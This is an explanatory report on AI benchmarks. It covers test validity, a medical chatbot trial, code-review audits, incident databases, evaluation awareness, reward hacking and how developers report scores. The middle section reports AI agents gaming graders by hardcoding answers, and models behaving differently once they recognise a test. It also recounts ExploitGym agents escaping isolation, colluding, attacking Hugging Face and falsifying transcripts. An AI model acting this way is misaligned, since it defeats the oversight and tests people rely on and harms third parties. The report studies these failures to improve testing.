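| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

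Most benchmarks had a definition, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. A contested definition can still be useful, because a hospital can read what a benchmark's makers meant by "harmless" and decide whether that matches its own meaning, instead of having to guess from the questions.

Benchmark designers often chose tasks for convenience, and 12.3% of the 445 benchmarks took all their tasks from material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will handle the awkward numbers in an engineer's calculations.

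The 16% figure means that most of these papers compared models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. These percentages are approximate because the coding involved judgement. When a second reviewer coded a random sample of 46 papers, the average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, so it is evidence about academic practice up to 2024.

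### When the cases change

Even with a clear definition and well-chosen tasks, a held-out test supports conclusions only about cases from the same source. Sean McGregor stresses this limit in an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*. If a developer collects data, shuffles it and sets part aside for testing, he says, "you're still in distribution", so the score cannot show how well the model will perform when the world changes. Distribution shift is the term for a difference between test cases and later cases.

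Suppose a medical model answers correctly for 95% of complete symptom descriptions and 60% of incomplete ones. If a tenth of the cases the developer collected are incomplete, the model will score about 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% on any test set drawn from them at random. If half of real patients leave something out, the same model's accuracy drops to 77.5%.

If separate scores were reported for complete and incomplete descriptions, a hospital that knew how often its patients write each kind could weight the scores to work out the accuracy to expect. But this works only for kinds of case that are in the test. If a new disease appears after the developer collected the data, the test contains no cases of it, so reweighting can't show how accurate the system is on that disease.

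McGregor's description fits a model that one team trains and tests on a single dataset. It fits GPQA less well, because GPQA is not a random sample held out from the web text used for training. Doing well on GPQA is harder for a language model than predicting more text from the same collection, but the statistical guarantee still covers only more questions like GPQA's. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend supporting wider claims by comparing performance across conditions, for example with stress tests and different groups of users.

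### The public and medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led by an Oxford team in 2024, that tested medical chatbots with people who might use them. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to imagine they were the patient, choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

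The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
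|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants with a chatbot. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how well participants chose the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversations. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full scenario. Participants then failed to pass on many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

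The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those participants supplied more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

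Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, the pass mark for human candidates. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while participants given a scenario with that condition scored below 20%. MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they could not be used to predict which scenarios participants would find hardest.

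Simulated patients did not reliably predict people's results. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Its average results for each scenario were unrelated to people's results on naming conditions, and only weakly related on levels of care. A language model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than a worried person does, and is better at recognising a good suggestion.

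The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also not ill, and real pain or fear could change how people describe symptoms and weigh advice. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well people would do with a current chatbot. But higher exam scores would not show that people do better with it, because high scores did not predict how well people did with the older models. A hospital would need to test the current model with its own patients, or with people like them.

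### Code that passes the checks

METR (2026) asked four software maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

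Maintainers can disagree with each other, and standards change over time. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores on the automatic checks were still an average of 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the original problem. These failures matter more because the benchmark had counted them as successes.

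METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the work. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The study measures how far a benchmark score overstates the quality of a first draft. It does not cover models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

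Automatic checks can also reject correct fixes, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the checks. To test this, it had them review failed fixes for 27 problems, and they found valid fixes for only one of the problems. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. A score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be raised by checks that miss faults and lowered by checks that reject good work, and how far these errors cancel out will differ from model to model.

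Passing more checks doesn't necessarily save programmers time either. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down open-source developers, even though the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR says the gap between what passes the checks and what maintainers would accept makes this slowdown slightly less surprising.

### Evidence after release

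Both studies observed people for a limited time, on tasks researchers had chosen. Once a model is in use, its operator can study real cases. McGregor describes monitoring as a form of benchmarking that stays current because new data keeps coming in. It also largely avoids distribution shift, since the cases come from the people who use the system.

Monitoring lacks an answer key. In the medical trial, the researchers knew which condition each participant was supposed to have. The operator of a chatbot sees a message about a headache and the model's reply, but not whether the person had a haemorrhage. A hospital could compare conversations with later diagnoses, but a company that never hears from the user again can't. Without such records, reviewers or another model must judge the replies from the text alone. Construct validity is then a problem for monitoring too, because someone has to define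 a harmful reply and show that the reviewers can recognise one.

Rare harms are hard to find, even for good reviewers. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a service with a million conversations a day, up to about 1,000 could contain dangerous advice. Operators can search for suspicious conversations instead of sampling at random, but they will mainly find the kinds of harm they thought to look for. Monitoring also finds a harm only after someone has been exposed to it, which is a reason to release a system to a small group first.

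The AI Incident Database records real-world harms caused by many AI systems, including ones whose operators publish nothing. McGregor started it on the model of databases in aviation, food safety and computer security. He reasons that nobody can prevent every accident the first time, but recording and studying accidents can make them less likely to recur.

Incident reports are useful even when nobody knows how often a failure happens. A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a system cannot fail in a certain way. Reports can also reveal failures that no test maker had imagined, and test makers can then write tasks to check whether other systems fail in the same way.

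Buyers and regulators often do need to know how often, and a collection of incidents cannot tell them. The number of reports about a system depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get reported.

An incident database contains only the number of reported incidents. Suppose it lists 20 incidents for one chatbot and 100 for another. If people use the second chatbot 50 times as much, and the same share of harms gets reported for both, the second causes harm at a tenth of the rate of the first. If harms from the second are instead ten times as likely to make the news, because it is famous, its rate is a hundredth of the first's. Similarly, a rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

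Press coverage also affects which harms appear. Journalists are more likely to write about a death, a lawsuit or a well-known company than about a small mistake that affects many people. Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and recovers a week later than necessary may never connect the two, and so never report the harm. A lack of reported incidents is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

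Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because airlines must report accidents and someone counts the flights. McGregor would like more databases run by specialists in particular fields, with the AI Incident Database linking them. The organisers of such a database could calculate incident rates if they had the power to require reports and the data to count uses. For most AI products, only the operator knows how many people use them and for what.

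## Models that recognise or exploit a test

Nearly every test relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in testing as in ordinary use. But many current models can often tell the two apart, and some find ways to pass a test without doing the task. In both cases, the test affects the behaviour that testers want to measure.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Researchers measure it by questioning the model, reading its reasoning or examining its internal signals, and these methods can give very different results.

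Researchers can show a model transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and ask it which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that the best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took its transcripts of ordinary use from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as used within the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This lets researchers check whether a model recognises a test by its task or by the simulated environment around it. But a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

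Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can have another model search it for remarks about being in a test. In system cards, the documents published with new models, developers mostly report how often such remarks appear. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, each probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that the information affects their answers. The probes also did not reliably predict whether a model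 would mention a test.

Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in both Claude Mythos Preview's text and its internal signals, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Only the internal signals indicated awareness in 6.5% of the model's turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. Reading the text alone would have missed about six in seven of the turns where either method indicated awareness. But the internal method missed most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test, so neither method can safely replace the other.

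### What developers have reported

The table's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, those for Mythos Preview come from the same notes, and those for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Model | Test | Evidence of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
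| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's behaviour tests | Voiced | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | Internal signals | about 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | Voiced | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | Voiced | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests | Voiced | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's deception tests | Voiced | 41.1% |

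In both comparisons, the newer model mentioned testing more often. On tests by Apollo, an outside research organisation, Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting.

Anthropic's models show the same trend. The company reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

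### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers can check this by altering the model's recognition of the test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient, and found no sign that the model intended to fool the tester. Even if that explanation is right, the test would overstate how well the model behaves in use.

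*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results from other models. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering internal signals changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in reasoning models with downloadable weights and found small effects at most.

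Removing a model's remarks about being tested may not stop it from recognising tests. To study this, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only during tests. The hints can show that the model has recognised a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

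Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the first figure overstates the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake offers little protection.

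### Passing without doing the task

An automatic grader checks something software can measure, which is rarely the same as what the tester wants. In programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified, any change that passes the hidden checks gets full marks, even if the model copied the answer or wrote code that works only for the cases checked. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers also use such checks as the reward in training, which is why researchers call passing the checks in these ways reward hacking. Training can therefore teach a model to pass the checks by whatever means work.

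How often models exploit a test depends greatly on the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the grader in 0% of cases, and the highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *SpecBench* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 84% on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about speeding up code, and the lowest rate among the three models tested was 70.5%. The gap between the measured score and the real result also grew as the models were given more steps. The models seem to make most of their real improvement in the early steps and increasingly find weaknesses in the scoring in later ones. A claim that a model "does not cheat" therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the time allowed.

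*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. The agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs in 0–2.1% of cases on clear problems and 22–44% on ambiguous ones. The higher figures are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from very few problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones hacked less, but the study could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks.

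*Coding or Cheating?* reports that on hard problems, leading agents tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some of them recognised that they were in a benchmark and exploited it anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of data. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

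OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack partly to the test. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents assigned those programs searched widely for other ways to pass.

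Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce valid flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and to make their cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face partly to look for records that would help.

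METR's analysis suggests that stealing solutions was usually a secondary aim for the agents, although The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's account, that they broke in for that purpose. The analysis covered 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Most showed some interest in both, with 97 of the 100 interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

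These numbers are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. METR did not check the classification of motives carefully. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading. The other agents ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that customers use.

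The evidence that the agents knew they were outside their task is stronger, because they often wrote that they were. Few held back as a result. Asking these models whether such an attack was allowed might have produced the right answer without predicting what they did.

### Why safety tests are more vulnerable

If a model solves a new mathematics problem without cheating, it can solve that problem, even if it recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, but recognising the test cannot give it an ability it lacks. A model can inflate its score by exploiting the grader, but a tester can often detect this by examining the model's work.

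A safety test is usually meant to show what a model will choose to do when nobody is testing it. A model that can refuse a harmful request during a test may still comply with it elsewhere. Suppose a model would cause harm in a share *h* of similar cases in real use. If it recognises a share *a* of the test cases and always behaves well in those, the test will show a harm rate of

(1 − a)h.

If the model recognises half the cases, the test will show half the true rate. If it recognises 95% of them, a true rate of 2% will look like 0.1%. Running more cases will make the estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate.

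Testers can try to correct for this by counting only the cases in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. But in some of those cases the model will have recognised the test without anyone detecting it. The cases they count may also be more ordinary than the ones they exclude, with fewer chances to do serious harm.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because Astra mentioned testing so often, and Apollo had only three days to test it, Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about how well-behaved the model is.

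### What testers can do about it

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic. Replaying real work is one way to make them so. In its coding comparison, OpenAI kept each past conversation up to the last turn, then had the new model, Astra, continue with simulated tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol was shown both continuations, it mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would give 50%, so the replays were fairly convincing. But Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice flaws that Sol misses.

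Replays also contain only the kinds of tasks that people already give to models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that many serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives these models. A model that knows enough about its own situation could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details are.

Reading transcripts as well as scores can expose a model that passed by cheating, or one that bases its behaviour on how it expects testers to grade it. OpenAI treats the second problem as similar to contamination, but its researchers warn that such reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes. Agents can also falsify transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, they falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although the changes METR found were small and obvious experiments.

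Testers can also plant a shortcut and see whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) provides 89 programming environments in which software automatically detects whether the model took the shortcut, so nobody has to judge its intentions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted forbidden flags in especially hard ExploitGym tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services, so it provides limited evidence about other situations. A model may also avoid a planted shortcut because it recognises the trap.

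Suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, addresses that problem more directly. But this requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers lack, and it may also affect other behaviour.

A developer can also decline to use a result it doesn't trust as evidence. Anthropic did this in the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025). The model had repeatedly recognised tests built around blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, so Anthropic said the full results were unrepresentative and withheld them. Readers therefore could not see how the model had behaved in those tests.

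## How developers run and report tests

Developers make many choices in running a test and reporting the score. They choose how to word the instructions, what software to put around the model, how many attempts to allow and which competitors to list beside it. They also choose whether to publish the results, and Anthropic withheld its test results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these choices are legitimate, but together they can change a score by more than the gap between the leading models.

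### From the questions to a score

GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester still has to write a prompt, the instructions that go with each question, and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running the test. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1.

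Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same, so the prompt may not have mattered. But a developer that tries several configurations and publishes the best result can gain a few points by luck.

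The scaffold matters much more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, the best score on that benchmark rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it.

A cheaper setup can produce a higher score. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, at a cost of $19,000, and a much lower score with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the adapted setup by saying that it matches how the company trains its models and runs them in ChatGPT. That is a good reason for a ChatGPT customer to prefer the higher score, but a comparison with another company's model would need to test both models in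 setups that suit them equally well.

How testers connect to a model can affect its score. They usually use an API, which lets their software send the model questions, and several companies may offer the same open model this way. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies. The model scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Many of the failures were empty or cut-off replies or refused connections. Epoch AI counted connection errors as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally avoids doing so in the scores it publishes.

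Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that hardware settings alone can change agents' coding scores by several points. The experiment ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with six levels of computing resources. ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports a 6-point gap between scores at the highest and lowest levels. Moderate extra resources mainly prevented crashes, but larger amounts let agents solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

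Developers sometimes can't run all of a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full test could be from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

The tester then has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Artificial Analysis at first rejected some multiple-choice answers from Meta's Llama 4 Scout because of their format. When it began to accept replies such as "The best answer is A", Scout's overall index rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The larger Llama 4 Maverick gained only one point.

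Some developers count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would succeed at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time. The gain on a whole test is usually smaller, because models tend to fail the same problems repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, even when any success in 32 runs counted. Extra attempts help only users who can tell which answer is right, for instance by running code. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does, was for success within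 four attempts. That score is not comparable to another model's score on a single attempt.

Finally, the developer picks the competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. It was comparing Sol's score on the adapted setup with Opus 5's score on the standard setup, where Sol had done much worse. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the standard setup's older interface put Sol at a disadvantage. Even if it did, running both models with their developers' best settings would have been fairer.

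### Which scores reach the announcement

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 for only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. A buyer who relies on announcements will therefore often find no common test for two models.

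Some of this variety has legitimate causes. A model that makes images needs different tests from one that writes code, and 28.1% of the benchmarks had only come out that year. The study also leaves out system cards, where developers often publish more results, so it is good evidence of what companies advertise but not of everything they disclose.

Developers also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of work as an agent, and xAI first labelled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues also found that developers kept using benchmarks after they had been criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and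 biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the criticism.

Published scores can be quite accurate. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the scores the companies had reported or, in Mistral's case, endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest overstatement was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer could have inflated its score by about 4 points without detection, but probably not by 10. The reruns could not show whether developers had left out less flattering tests.

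### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, for models with scores sᵢ and sⱼ,

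P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400)).

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the version they chose to release. They attributed 27 such versions to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories.

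Testing many versions can raise the published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true score *s*, and each measured score differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise with standard error σ. The chance that any one version scores more than 2σ too high is about 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best measured score will be

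s + 2.0σ.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around 21 points, so the standard error was roughly 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. A model with a true lead of 22 points would win only 53% of contests, but an error of that size could still move a model several places up the leaderboard.

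Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise. Arena's better argument is that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. If a version is chosen after 1,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more, the selection affects only a quarter of its votes, and an error of 22 points shrinks to about 5.5. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

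Singh and colleagues also published much larger estimates, based on simulated versions that differed in quality, but these are less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

Real versions of a model differ, and if a developer picks one that voters truly prefer, its advantage will last as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other work. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena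 replied that the result may not apply to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

The two sides also disagreed about who had access. Arena says that it let any developer test as many versions as its systems could handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear. The two sides' figures for open models are similar once both kinds of open model are counted. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. Arena's total was 40.9%.

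Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena tests models for customers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Roof and Drew. Its paid evaluation service had passed $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to The Next Web (2026).

Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If Arena has tested a model before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the risk that the model scored well in private testing by luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, but the rules require neither.

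### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second. It fell to fifth when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of replies, and the downloadable version of Maverick later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder. In the more than 2,000 contests that the site published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted replies with many emojis.

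The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. But anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one that was ranked. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. Training on test sets is a different complaint, however, and setup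 problems cannot explain why Meta had submitted another version.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark supports the view that this was deliberate, but he may not have witnessed the decisions himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama.

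### Incentives and intent

Most buyers don't have the time or expertise to examine how a developer ran its tests. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner of Surge, which makes its own benchmarks, argues that buyers therefore rely on whichever leaderboard is popular. He adds that marketing pressure and office politics can keep a company working to raise a score after users have stopped noticing any improvement.

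A simple example shows why companies may do this even if they would all prefer credible scores. Suppose two firms have equally good models and share a market worth 100. A firm that reports flattering scores takes 10 from a rival that reports plain ones. If both report flattering scores, neither gains market share, but buyers trust the scores less and the whole market shrinks to 90.

| | B reports plainly | B flatters |
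|---|---|---|
| A reports plainly | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
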